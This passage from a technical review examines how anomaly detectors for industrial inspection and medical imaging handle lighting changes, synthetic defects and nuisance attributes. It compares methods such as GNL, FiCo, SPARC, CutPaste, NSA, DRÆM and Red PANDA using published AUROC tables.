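where $c_{(i)}$ and $v_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest values in the test and training images, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 on MVTec AD. Suppose a dim image has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the training image has 2, 4, 6 and 8. The test values become 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 but stay in their original positions, so the picture keeps its layout and becomes half as dim.

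Cao and colleagues argue that this matching changes little if the test image already comes from the training conditions. That is plausible for good products but may not be true of defective ones. If a normal surface has a value of 5 everywhere and a defect has a value of 1, matching raises the defect to 3 and removes half the difference. The same photograph can also get different scores on different runs because of the random choice.

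### Restoring the information the student ignores

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Filter or Compensate*, criticize GNL for the disagreement described above, in which the student ignores a change that the teacher's features still reflect. Their method, FiCo, adds a small network $C_k$ after each student block, so that the student's output at level $k$ is $f_k+C_k(f_k)$. The student's features $f_k$ should be free of lighting and style, and $C_k$ should put back the lighting and style information that the teacher's features contain. Training therefore requires the sum to match the teacher's features for the altered copies too, which GNL does not require.

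A further module helps separate the two kinds of information during training. It makes the additions at the deeper levels consistent with those at the last block, where edges and colours are easiest to separate from the content. FiCo drops this module after training but keeps GNL's test-time matching.

### Results on altered industrial images

Both studies altered the MVTec AD test images in four ways. These are the AUROCs, in percent, with two versions of GNL because Chen and colleagues also ran it themselves:

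| Detector | Original | Brightness | Contrast | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD (one-class) | 70.0 | 55.2 | 50.1 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| f-AnoGAN (reconstruction) | 75.7 | 48.4 | 49.3 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| SimpleNet | 99.4 | 90.6 | 71.7 | 91.6 | 76.1 |
| PatchCore (patch-memory) | 99.1 | 96.0 | 92.1 | 97.2 | 93.9 |
| RD4AD (teacher-student) | 98.6 | 96.5 | 94.1 | 98.9 | 90.1 |
| GNL | 98.0 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.8 | 94.1 |
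| GNL, second run | 97.7 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 93.7 |
| FiCo | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 95.0 |

GNL scored 3.3 points higher than RD4AD under changed contrast and 4.0 higher under noise, but only 0.9 higher under changed brightness. It scored 0.6 points lower on the original images and 1.1 lower under blur. PatchCore came close to GNL on noise and blur without any augmentation, so GNL's clearest advantage over it is on contrast. SimpleNet, which trains a small network to separate normal features from artificially disturbed ones, did better than PatchCore on the original images but far worse on the altered ones.

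The table uses the third of five severity levels. At the two highest levels of contrast change, GNL's AUROC fell to about 90%, while RD4AD and two augmented versions of it lost about 30 to 35 points.

One comparison gives some idea of what GNL's penalties add. RD4AD trained with AugMix but without the penalties scored 96.3% on the original images, 95.1% under changed brightness and 95.4% under blur, all lower than RD4AD alone. It gained less than a point on contrast and noise. But Cao and colleagues mention removing only brightness and contrast changes from this version. If it still included slanted and shifted images, these could explain part of its lower scores.

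FiCo beat the second run of GNL by 0.7 to 1.5 points in every column. This is the fairer comparison because Cao and colleagues used a smaller teacher network in their own run.

Each column is a separate test under a single condition, so the table does not show the kind of loss SALAD had when Efe and Temizel mixed conditions. Chen and colleagues show a few examples in which FiCo gives good products lower scores than GNL does, but neither study measures how much the scores change when only the lighting changes.

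### Results on photographs and drawings

PACS is a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of seven subjects, such as elephants and houses. The detector trains on photographs of one subject and has to flag images of the others. Style therefore serves as the artifact, and the anomaly is a different subject instead of a defect.

| Detector | Photographs | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
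|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD4AD | 81.5 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 55.1 |
| RD4AD with test-time matching | 81.1 | 64.4 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| RD4AD with similarity losses | 85.7 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| GNL | 87.7 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 62.4 |
| GNL, second run | 87.5 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| FiCo | 89.7 | 67.6 | 70.9 | 62.3 |

Test-time matching helped most on art, and the similarity losses helped most on cartoons and photographs. On sketches, each added about two points alone, but together they added seven. The gains are larger than on MVTec AD, but style still has a strong effect. GNL scores almost 20 points lower on cartoons than on photographs, and about 25 points lower on sketches.

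The two GNL results for sketches differ by 4.3 points, so FiCo either improves on GNL by 4.2 points or ties with it, depending on which run is the baseline. Testing FiCo's parts separately also gives only limited support to its explanation of GNL's errors. Adding the compensation networks alone raised the average on PACS from 69.7% to 70.1%. Most of the improvement came with the filtering module and an additional consistency loss.

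### Calibrating on a few good products

Augmentation requires somebody to guess how conditions will change. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, instead use up to eight images from the new conditions that an inspector has confirmed to be normal. SPARC works with detectors that compare patch features and needs no training. For each position in the image, it finds the directions in which the calibration images' features differ from one another. It then removes variation along those directions:

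$$f'=f-VV^{\top}(f-\mu),$$

where $f$ is the feature of a new image, $\mu$ is the average over the calibration images, and the columns of $V$ are the directions. With $k$ images there are at most $k-1$ directions. SPARC applies the same correction to the stored training features and rebuilds the detector's store from them.

Suppose two calibration images have the features (2, 5) and (4, 5) at some position. The average is (3, 5), and the images differ only in the first value, so SPARC sets that value to 3 in every image. This removes the effect of a defect that changes only the first value, while any change to the second value remains. If the new lamp has also raised the second value from 1 to 5 in every image, SPARC does not correct that difference from the training images. The calibration images therefore have to include the variation in lighting, which eight pictures under the same new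 lamp would not.

On MVTec AD 2, a newer benchmark that shows the same objects under several kinds of lighting, SPARC raised PatchCore's AUROC from 68.7% to 83.6%. But the calibration images came from the test set, so the remaining test images could show the same objects under different lighting. Han and colleagues repeated the test without any pictures of the calibration objects:

| Detector | AUROC without SPARC | Gain in the main test | Gain without the calibration objects |
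|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 68.7 | 14.8 | 0.6 |
| AnomalyDINO | 71.7 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| PaDiM | 59.9 | 21.7 | 2.0 |
| SubspaceAD | 70.9 | 14.9 | 5.4 |

PatchCore's remaining gain is well within the standard deviation of 2.1 points across random choices of calibration images. Of the seven affected detectors, only SubspaceAD, which measures the distance from a set of typical normal directions, gains more than about three points.

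The formula suggests why repeated objects matter so much. SPARC turns every calibration image into the average, as in the example, where both become exactly (3, 5), so another picture of the same object will probably end up close to that average. Good products that appeared in the calibration set get low anomaly scores because SPARC has removed what is particular to them. Defective products were not in that set and keep more of their differences. In a factory where each product passes the camera once, the smaller gains are a better guide to how much SPARC would help.

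Han and colleagues also calibrated on training images and found almost no benefit. They conclude that SPARC removes variation specific to the new conditions. The repeated objects could also explain this result, because the training images do not show the objects in the test set.

The correction also removes some evidence of defects. On MVTec AD 2, 11.9% of the squared difference between defective patches and the calibration average lay in the removed directions, as did 19.5% on VisA. If defects pointed in random directions, the share would be at most 0.46%. AnomalyDINO lost 1.6 points on VisA, where the test images have no planned change in conditions. Unnoticed defects among the calibration images cause further losses. When three of the eight calibration images were defective, PatchCore's gain in the main test fell from 14.8 to 2.6 points, and with four it became a loss of 1.7.

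Simpler ways of matching features did little to help PatchCore on MVTec AD 2. Matching the overall spread and correlations of the new features to those of the training images lowered its AUROC by 3.1 points, and using all the normal test images instead of eight did not improve this method. Recomputing the feature network's internal averages from the eight images lowered AUROC by 1.3 points, while blending them with the original averages raised it by 1.8. These results suggest that matching overall statistics is not enough to handle real changes in lighting, but they do not rule out GNL's matching, which works differently and on a trained student.

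### Real lamps and compressed files

*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tests a detector that rebuilds an image's features from a few normal prototypes. In a small comparison on MVTec AD 2, using more prototypes made detection steadier under one changed lighting condition, but not localization. Image-level AUROC fell by 1.7 points with six prototypes and 5.1 with one. A measure of how well the anomaly map covers each defect at low false alarm rates fell by 9.3 points with six and 4.3 with one. The comparison uses a single training run, and each combination of product and lighting has only 4 to 12 normal images.

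The benchmark's private test images allow a cleaner comparison. *SuperADD* (2026) explains that one set keeps the training lighting, while another shows the same scenes under a mixture of familiar and new lighting. A swap test needs paired images like these, with a score for each image and not just averages. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) also provides images that could be used for a swap test, showing specimens under ten controlled lighting conditions.

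None of the experiments with GNL, FiCo or SPARC varies JPEG quality. An operator could add compression to the augmentation by saving each normal image at several quality settings, but the range of settings matters because heavy compression can erase a faint scratch. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. If a scratch contributes a strength of 16 to a pattern, a step of 10 rounds that to 20, but a step of 40 rounds it to 0.

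Training on copies with the larger step penalizes a network for responding to any normal texture this faint, so the network will probably become less sensitive to equally faint scratches. In a patch-memory detector, the heavily compressed copies add smooth patches to the store, so a worn spot that has lost its texture may look normal. The quality settings should therefore cover what the cameras and software produce, and little beyond that.

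### When a defect looks like the augmentation

A detector that ignores a change in lighting, compression or style cannot flag a defect that looks exactly like that change. For example, a white tablet that has turned yellow can look the same as a white tablet under a yellow lamp, so a detector trained to ignore yellow light will miss the yellowed tablet.

The background can help distinguish the two cases, because a yellow lamp also changes the colour of the belt. A detector that uses the whole image could use this cue, but one that compares separate patches cannot. Masking the background would remove the cue.

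*Visual Anomaly Detection in Production Line* (Ashraf, 2026) describes a case where the conflict is hard to avoid, the inspection of small steel sleeves whose reflections differ from one photograph to the next. Some dents show only as a slight change in tone, and a typical dent or scratch covers about 0.08% of the image. A range of random brightness changes wide enough to include the reflections could easily include those dents too. Strong geometric changes improved Ashraf's image-level results, though Cao and colleagues removed some changes of this type from GNL. The two choices are compatible because the right alterations depend on the product. A rotated sleeve is still good, but a rotated transistor may be a defect.

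The published averages could hide a loss of this kind, since neither Cao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues break down their results by defect type. GNL loses only about 0.65 points on the original MVTec AD images, but the average would drop by about that much if detection of just 1.4% of the defective images fell from an AUROC of 98% to chance, and those images could all show discoloration.

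An operator can check for this by measuring the effects of both the lamp and a colour defect on the score. If augmentation reduces the lamp's effect from 2 to 0.5 and the defect's from 4 to 1, the lamp still has half the effect of the defect. The detector has become less sensitive to colour in general, so it is no better at telling discoloured products from dimly lit ones.

### Changes outside the augmented set

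GNL's results show that robustness can extend to some changes that were not simulated. AugMix's standard operations include neither noise nor blur, yet GNL gained four points under noise, although it lost one under blur. The contrast result is less informative because AugMix normally includes an automatic contrast adjustment, which may have prepared the detector for the test.

Simulated lighting is also simpler than real lighting. A program can darken all the pixels by the same rule, while moving a lamp shifts shadows and reflections and can make parts of a metal surface completely white. The MVTec AD results for GNL and FiCo come only from simulated changes, so a gain of three points under lower contrast is weak evidence that either method would help when a lamp moves.

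Cao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did not check whether their detectors had come to rely more on an artifact outside the augmented set, such as an image border. Han and colleagues did not check this for SPARC either. The noise and blur results come closest to such a check, but they are AUROCs, which do not measure how much the score depends on noise or blur. RD4AD's AUROC was 0.3 points higher under blur than on the original images, and GNL's was 0.2 points lower. The half-point difference between these changes could be a sign of displacement, but it is too small to tell.

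Displacement is possible in principle because GNL and FiCo retrain the student. The similarity losses reduce the effect of lighting on the score, but if every altered copy keeps the same border, nothing in the training limits the border's effect. A swap test on the border before and after retraining would show whether that effect had grown.

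## Training against synthetic defects and outside images

Some methods train a detector on examples it should reject, which randomized copies of normal images don't provide. These examples are either outside images, which show something unrelated to the product, or synthetic defects, which are flaws that software adds to normal images.

An image with a synthetic defect has the same border, lighting and compression as the normal image it was made from. If these properties vary across the training images, relying on them only causes errors, so training favours features that respond to the flaw. But adding the flaw can also introduce artifacts, such as the sharp edge of a pasted patch. Suppose a simple detector weights each feature by how much it differs between normal and synthetic images. If pasting raises an edge feature $E$ by 4 and a surface feature $S$ by 1, the score is $4E+S$. A real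 stain with a soft outline that raises $S$ by 1 then adds 1 to the score, while a faint printed line on a good product that raises $E$ by 0.5 adds 2.

### Outside images

Training with outside images rewards any feature that separates them from the normal images, which is how the detector built by Liznerski and colleagues came to rely on a watermark in horse pictures. The same training can also direct a detector to the right object. With airplanes from CIFAR-10 as the normal class, the detector's heatmaps concentrated more on the bird, ship or truck in anomalous pictures as the number of outside images grew, though the evidence is only a few example pictures.

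The outside images in that experiment came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but the same image size and format. Web photographs would match a factory's own images less closely. If the factory's camera saved uncompressed files, a network could separate the two sets by compression alone, and good and defective products would both get low anomaly scores. No published study appears to have measured this effect in an inspection system.

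Liznerski and colleagues compared two sets of outside images on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. They treated one type of clothing as normal and tested on the others. Greyscale photographs from CIFAR-100 gave an AUROC about three points higher than handwritten characters from EMNIST. This is a little surprising, because photographs rarely have the black background of the clothing pictures and should be easy to reject by background alone. Their greater variety of shapes and textures may have made up for this. They show heatmaps for both versions but do not measure how much either score depends on the background, so the three-point difference is weak evidence about artifact reliance.

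The average AUROC on Fashion-MNIST was 89%, compared with 93% for an earlier one-class detector that used no outside images. The two detectors have different networks, so the outside images may not have caused the lower score. In another experiment, with acorns as the normal class, the detector tended to treat green and brown areas as normal and areas of other colours, such as a red barn or white snow, as anomalous. It did not rely on colour alone, since it flagged a green caterpillar and accepted an acorn on a red background.

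Liznerski and colleagues considered outside photographs uninformative for MVTec AD, where anomalies are small flaws in the normal product. They instead added coloured blobs, which they call "confetti noise", to normal images.

### Pasted patches

A coloured blob is easy to recognise by its colour. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, made the task harder by cutting a small rectangle out of a normal image and pasting it back at a random position, sometimes after rotating it or changing its colours. A network learns to tell these images from untouched ones. The detector then ignores the network's verdict and measures how far the features $f(x)$ of a new image lie from those of normal images:

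$$o(x)=\tfrac12\,(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the normal features.

Li and colleagues also varied what filled the rectangle. These are the AUROCs on real MVTec AD defects, in percent:

| Fill | Textures | Objects | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 64.9 | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| Average colour | 65.5 | 78.1 | 73.9 |
| Random colour | 70.5 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
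| Confetti noise | 80.1 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Patch from the same image | 91.7 | 90.5 | 90.9 |

The flat fills gave the worst results, probably because the network could solve the task by detecting a uniform rectangle. On screws, training with grey rectangles gave an AUROC of 17.6%, so defective screws usually scored lower than good ones. Pasted patches remove this cue because they have the product's colours and texture, but they still leave a seam.

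A version that also pasted thin strips, and trained the network to distinguish them from the larger patches, reached 95.2%. In a plot of its features, the real defects barely overlapped with the pasted examples but were still separate from normal images, so the features generalize to some defects unlike the synthetic ones. Li and colleagues also tested the detector on pasted digits, hearts and other shapes, where it averaged 98.3%. This test is weaker evidence, because a detector that responded only to sharp edges could also do well.

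### Blending away the seam

*The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) directly tests the effect of a seam, though on deepfake classifiers, by changing the brightness of the face in real photographs. When the changed area had a sharp boundary, a 10% change was enough for an AUROC above 96%, but matching that with a blurred boundary took a change of about 60%. One classifier was noticeably less sensitive, so the strength of the effect depends on the model.

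For anomaly detectors, the closest evidence comes from Schlüter, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*. Their method, NSA, takes a patch from one normal image, resizes it and blends it into another using Poisson image editing. If $g$ is the patch and $f^*$ the image that receives it, the blended area $f$ solves

$$\min_f\int_\Omega\lVert\nabla f-\nabla g\rVert^2\quad\text{with } f=f^*\text{ on the border of }\Omega.$$

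Blending keeps the brightness changes inside the patch but matches the surrounding image at the border. Suppose a patch with brightness values 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 goes onto a surface of brightness 0.6. Pasting it unchanged creates a jump of 0.3 at each end. Blending shifts the values to 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, which removes the jumps and keeps the bright spot.

Blending can also erase the defect. A uniform patch of 0.3 would become 0.6 everywhere, and labeling it defective would train the network on a wrong label. NSA therefore bases each pixel's label on how much that pixel changed. For changed pixels, the label is $1/(1+e^{-k(\Delta-y_0)})$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the change and $k$ and $y_0$ are set for each product. Unchanged pixels get a label of 0.

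Schlüter and colleagues trained the same type of network on several kinds of synthetic defect and tested it on real MVTec AD defects:

| Synthetic defect | Textures | Objects | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | 82.4 | 85.6 | 84.5 |
| Semi-transparent patch, same position in both images | 82.4 | 81.6 | 81.9 |
| Poisson-blended patch, same position in both images | 91.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 |
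| NSA, yes-or-no labels | 96.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| NSA, graded labels | 98.6 | 96.5 | 97.2 |

Comparing the second and third rows best isolates the effect of the seam, because both methods take the patch from the same position and use the same kind of label. Blending raised the AUROC by an average of seven points, with gains in 13 of the 15 categories. The AUROC fell on capsules and hazelnuts, where the blended defects may have been too faint. Blending also changes the brightness inside the patch, which could account for some of the average gain.

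The 11-point difference between pasted patches and NSA with yes-or-no labels is harder to attribute to blending, because NSA also resizes its patches and takes them from a different image. Both rows use NSA's rules for choosing the size and position of patches. When Schlüter and colleagues kept the blending but switched to the original CutPaste's rules, the AUROC on screws fell from 90.2% to 56.3%. For screws, which fill little of the picture, the size and position of the patches mattered at least as much as the seam.

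On chest X-rays, the network trained on pasted patches reached only 59.8% for male patients and 56.2% for female patients, while NSA reached about 93% for both. This fits the argument in *Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation* (2021) that a detector trained on obvious edges generalizes poorly to disease, which often has no obvious edges. But in one X-ray, NSA responded more to tubes on the patient's chest than to the marked finding, so blending did not prevent false responses to medical equipment, which was probably rare in the healthy training images.

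Schlüter and colleagues also show that NSA can detect real flaws very different from its blended patches, including white writing on hazelnuts and misplaced transistors. They warn that it can miss subtle defects that differ greatly from the synthetic ones, and it sometimes missed very small defects.

Together, these results suggest that blending removes part of the reliance on seams. They do not rule out that the detector has shifted its reliance to other artifacts, because blending leaves traces too. The software produced visible artifacts where a patch border ran close to a strong edge, such as the outline of the product. Schlüter and colleagues reduced these by changing the blending settings for objects. Resizing a patch probably also smooths its fine noise, and Poisson editing preserves that difference in texture. A detector that no longer responds to seams could learn to respond to unusually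 smooth areas.

### Comparing an image with a repaired copy

Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021), in *DRÆM*, kept unrealistic defects and changed the detector. Their software creates an irregular mask $M$ from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, and fills it with an unrelated texture $A$, such as a fabric or a honeycomb:

$$I_a=(1-M)\odot I+M\odot\big[(1-\beta)I+\beta A\big].$$

Here $I$ is the normal image, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the opacity $\beta$ varies between 0.1 and 1. One network learns to restore $I$ from the damaged image $I_a$. A second network receives $I_a$ and the restored image and marks the defect. It can therefore learn how far a region departs from its normal appearance instead of memorizing the added textures.

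The full detector reached an AUROC of 98.0% on MVTec AD, but the second network alone reached only 93.9%. Zavrtanik and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting to the synthetic defects. With the restored image available, the appearance of the defects mattered much less. AUROC was still 96.9% with rectangular masks and 96.2% with plain colours. Plain colours harmed localization more, lowering average precision from 68.4% to 56.5%.

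DRÆM gets good results with hard-edged masks, so a seam in the training data need not ruin detection. Many MVTec AD defects, such as cracks and scratches, also have sharp edges, and responding to edges may even help detect them. Restoring the image and comparing it with the damaged version reduces overfitting to texture, but could leave some reliance on edges because the two versions differ most abruptly at the mask's edge. Missing parts also remain difficult. When a transistor lead was cut off, DRÆM marked only a small region because the background visible in the lead's place was familiar from training.

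In *DSR*, Zavrtanik et al. (2022) create the defects in the network's features instead of in the image. They argue that this makes it harder for the restoring network to overfit to the defects' appearance. This leaves no pixel seam to learn, but the altered features could still form a recognisable pattern that real defects lack.

### Real defects unlike the synthetic ones

*Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods outside the usual benchmarks, on 3,085 images of reusable transport containers. Even good containers are worn and discoloured. A simple classifier trained on real normal images and DRÆM's synthetic defects had an AUROC of 65% on real defects. DRÆM, DSR and SuperSimpleNet, which also creates defects in feature space, reached 87% to 90% without training on any real defects.

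Wahyudi and colleagues compared the synthetic and real defects by measuring the average change each caused in a pretrained network's features. An angle of 0° between the two changes means they point in the same direction, and 90° means they are unrelated. The angle was 73° for synthetic defects made with their own recipe, compared with 23° between two halves of the real defects. The recipe raised the classifier's AUROC only to 70%. On MVTec AD textures, where the angle was 42°, the same kind of classifier reached 99.5% with synthetic defects alone.

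This is good evidence that a classifier can learn features of synthetic defects that do not carry over to real ones, though the angle does not show that the seam or any other particular artifact is the cause. The results for the other three detectors suggest that their synthetic defects only need to differ from normal images. Ten types of noise gave similar results. More carefully sized and placed defects did not help, and SuperSimpleNet fell to 42% with them because their masks were too small.

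A detector can also miss whole types of defect that its training set lacks. In *ISP-AD* (2025), a supervised model trained only on synthetic defects missed 28 real ones, 23 of which were spread over an area. Adding some real defects to the training set removed up to 93% of the misses.

*Many tasks make light work* (2023) describes a way to check for overfitting before real defects are available. It adds several kinds of synthetic anomaly, based on blending, deformation or changes in intensity, to medical scans and holds some kinds out for validation. A detector that only recognises blended patches should do poorly on a deformation. The check is less useful if all the synthetic anomalies share a trace, such as one left by the same resizing method.

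### Defects made by image generators

Image generators can draw a plausible dent or stain, which should reduce the problem of unnatural textures. But some redraw the whole picture, and Das, Gangireddy and colleagues (2026) note in *FLASH* that the new image can differ from the original in scale, position and individual pixels. If every defective training image came from a generator and every normal one from a camera, a detector could separate them without using the defect.

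FLASH limits this by copying only the defect. It aligns the generated picture with the original, matches their brightness and looks for pixels whose difference $S(p)$ stands out from the differences around them:

$$Z(p)=\frac{S(p)-\mu_{\mathcal N(p)}}{\max(\sigma_{\mathcal N(p)},\epsilon)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S$ in the neighbourhood $\mathcal N(p)$, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by a value near zero. The software cuts out the region it finds and blends it into other camera images. The rest of each image is free of generator traces, but the pasted region can still contain them, along with traces of the blending.

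Das and colleagues used these images to choose alarm thresholds for detectors on MVTec AD 2. The thresholds gave an F1 score of 78.1% on real defects, compared with 83.6% for thresholds chosen using real defects. Traces could contribute to this gap if they raise the scores of generated defects, because a threshold based on those scores may then be too high for real ones. The F1 scores alone are not enough to tell whether this happened.

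Other results with generated defects leave the same question open. In *SynSur*, Kühn (2026) trained supervised models to find pits and scratches. He found that generated defects could not replace real ones, though adding them to real data helped in some configurations. Either traces left by the generator or a lack of variety could explain why synthetic data alone was not enough. *DefectFill* (2025) trains its generator on real examples of each defect category, so good results on those categories are weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar defects.

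No published study appears to have measured whether an anomaly detector trained on generated defects responds to the generator's traces. A placebo edit could test this by having the generator redraw part of a good product without a defect, then blending the patch into a camera image the same way as a generated defect. If a generated defect raises the anomaly score by 4 and the harmless patch raises it by 3, most of the detector's response comes from the generator or the blending. Repeating the test with a patch from another camera image would help separate the two.

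## Learning features that ignore a labelled nuisance

Nobody can list every way a product can go wrong, so synthetic defects always leave out some real ones. An operator usually knows more about which differences between images should not matter. A factory with four cameras can record which one took each normal image, and a hospital knows which scanner produced each scan. Some methods use such labels to train features that stay the same when the camera or scanner changes. The operator labels only this nuisance attribute and needs no examples of defects.

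The labels are most useful when the normal images are unbalanced. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) gives the example of traffic videos in which all the taxi drivers are women and all the bus drivers are men. A detector trained on these videos is likely to flag a woman who drives a bus lawfully. She is a pseudo-anomaly, unusual only in the nuisance attribute.

Nuisance labels can take little effort to collect. Software can automatically record which camera took each image. In a test by Cohen and colleagues, CLIP, a network that matches images with text, distinguished photographs of shoes from sketches with 99.97% accuracy.

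### How Red PANDA trains its features

Red PANDA starts from a network trained on ImageNet and retrains it on the normal images, which it first divides into groups with the same nuisance label. The main loss pushes apart the features of images in the same group:

$$L_{\text{con}}=\log\sum_{n_i=n_j}e^{\,\text{sim}(f(x_i),\,f(x_j))},$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the feature of image $i$, $n_i$ is its nuisance label, and sim is the cosine similarity.

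The sum leaves out pairs from different groups. If it included them, the network could lower the loss by giving each camera its own region of the feature space. All images in a group come from the same camera, so encoding the camera does not help tell them apart. The loss also tends to spread each group evenly over the sphere on which the features lie. If every group covers the sphere in the same way, the features no longer indicate which camera took an image.

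Two further losses stop the network from discarding too much. One keeps the features of slightly altered copies of an image similar. The other trains a generator $G$ to rebuild each image from its features and its nuisance label:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_i \ell\big(x_i,\,G(f(x_i),n_i)\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the visual difference. Because the generator receives the label separately, the features don't need to contain it, but they do need everything else that the generator uses to rebuild the image.

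Red PANDA drops the generator at scoring time and works like any other nearest-neighbour detector, so the operator doesn't need to know the nuisance labels of new images. Cohen and colleagues argue that even when the features are evenly spread, a space with so many dimensions still has sparse regions where an anomaly could stand out.

Features can have the same distribution in every group but mean different things in each. Suppose two cameras each photograph equal numbers of red and blue bottles. The network could give the first camera's red bottles the same features as the second camera's blue ones, and vice versa. The distributions would match, but the features would confuse the two colours. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the features often align correctly in practice.

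### Measuring false alarms on pseudo-anomalies

To test the method, Cohen and colleagues removed some combinations of object and nuisance from the training images and used them as pseudo-anomalies. They report three measures, all of them AUROCs:

- The AD score compares true anomalies with all normal test images, including the pseudo-anomalies.
- The PA score compares pseudo-anomalies with normal images whose combination of attributes occurred in training. A score of 0.5 means the unusual combination makes no difference to the ranking, and a higher one means more false alarms.
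- The RA score compares true anomalies with pseudo-anomalies.

In Cars3D, the nuisance is the camera angle and the true anomalies are five unfamiliar car models. In SmallNORB, the nuisance is also the camera angle, and the anomalies are unfamiliar objects such as a deer. In Edges2Shoes, the nuisance is whether a picture is a photograph or a sketch, and the anomalies are slippers.

| Dataset | Features | AD score | PA score | RA score |
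|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | Pretrained, unchanged | 0.946 | 0.564 | 0.916 |
| Cars3D | One contrastive loss for all images | 0.780 | 0.519 | 0.741 |
| Cars3D | Red PANDA | 0.985 | 0.506 | 0.980 |
| SmallNORB | Pretrained, unchanged | 0.908 | 0.819 | 0.768 |
| SmallNORB | One contrastive loss for all images | 0.805 | 0.728 | 0.638 |
| SmallNORB | Red PANDA | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.943 |
| Edges2Shoes | Pretrained, unchanged | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.455 |
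| Edges2Shoes | One contrastive loss for all images | 0.567 | 0.642 | 0.510 |
| Edges2Shoes | Red PANDA | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.719 |

On SmallNORB, Red PANDA cut the PA score's excess over 0.5 by about three quarters and improved detection. Three repeat runs averaged 0.553, slightly better than the figure in the table. Training with a single contrastive loss did much worse, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the grouping.

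The PA score is hard to interpret without the other two, because a detector that scores at random would also get 0.5. CSI, a detector that learns its features without pretraining, had a PA score of 0.556 on SmallNORB, lower than Red PANDA's 0.581. But its AD score was only 0.618, so it barely distinguished samples of any kind.

On Edges2Shoes, detection rose from chance to 0.781, but the PA score was higher than with unchanged features, so Red PANDA still relied strongly on the type of picture. Cohen and colleagues write that pseudo-anomalies scored higher than true anomalies here. Their RA score of 0.719 contradicts this, since it means the true anomaly scored higher in 72% of pairs.

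A likely explanation is that the groups have less in common in Edges2Shoes than in Cars3D and SmallNORB. In Cars3D and SmallNORB, each camera angle lacks just one type of object, so the groups are almost the same. In Edges2Shoes, only the photographs include boots and only the sketches include sandals. Making the two distributions match could put photographed boots where the sketched sandals are, leaving no suitable place for a photographed sandal. Cohen and colleagues expect results to get much worse when groups have very little in common.

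All three tests also differ greatly from industrial inspection. The images were 64 by 64 pixels and the anomalies were whole unfamiliar objects, so the results don't show whether a detector trained this way could still detect a scratch.

### Matching normal images across environments

*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of label in a penalty that can be added to existing detectors. The paper calls each source of images, such as a hospital, an environment.

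The argument starts from the causal assumption that an image has a part $X_a$, which determines whether it is anomalous, and a part $X_e$, which contains its style. The environment $E$ influences only $X_e$. Features $Z$ that depend only on $X_a$ must then have the same distribution in every environment if anomalies are equally common in each. If one hospital treats sicker patients, its images will contain more tumours, and good features should reflect that. The feature distributions then have to be compared between images with the same status $W$, healthy with healthy and diseased with diseased.

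The training set contains only normal images, for which $W=0$, so the penalty can compare only those:

$$\Omega=\sum_{e\neq e'}\text{MMD}\big(p(Z\mid W=0,E=e),\;p(Z\mid W=0,E=e')\big).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples. It is small when features from one hospital are, on average, as similar to the other hospital's features as to each other. The detector trains on its usual loss plus a multiple of $\Omega$.

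The penalty never includes anomalies, so their features can still change with the environment. Suppose a new camera has a flash that reflects only off scratches. Good products look the same with both cameras, so the penalty is zero, but scratched products look different. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that matching the normal images is enough when an object's style does not depend on whether it is normal or anomalous. That condition fails here because the flash shows up only on scratched products.

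Matching distributions is also necessary but not sufficient for ignoring the environment, because the penalty can reach zero even with the same confusion of red and blue bottles that can make Red PANDA fail.

### Results on tissue samples and birds

Carvalho and colleagues added the penalty to six detectors, including Red PANDA. Their most realistic test used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node images from five hospitals that differ in staining, equipment and patients. They trained the detectors on healthy tissue from two or three hospitals and tested them on finding tumours in images from the others.

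The study reports gains of 2 to 8 points of AUROC. This matches the results with two training hospitals, where each detector's average gain was between 1.8 and 8.3 points. However, the paper prints exactly the same numbers for handwritten digits, so one of the two tables must be wrong. The error is probably in the digits table, because it includes CFA, a detector that Carvalho and colleagues could not get to work on digits. With three training hospitals, the gains were smaller, and two detectors gained less than a point.

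The second test used Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water scenes (*ExMap*, 2024). Carvalho and colleagues trained on 3,498 birds on land and 184 on water. They name water birds as the normal class, but it was almost certainly land birds, because *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives these same counts for land birds and lists only 56 water birds on land.

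These are the AUROCs without and with the penalty, in percent. The Camelyon17 column averages the two new hospitals after training on three.

| Detector | Camelyon17, new hospitals | Waterbirds, land | Waterbirds, water |
|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM (teacher-student) | 75.3 → 77.1 | 69.9 → 72.4 | 63.0 → 69.8 |
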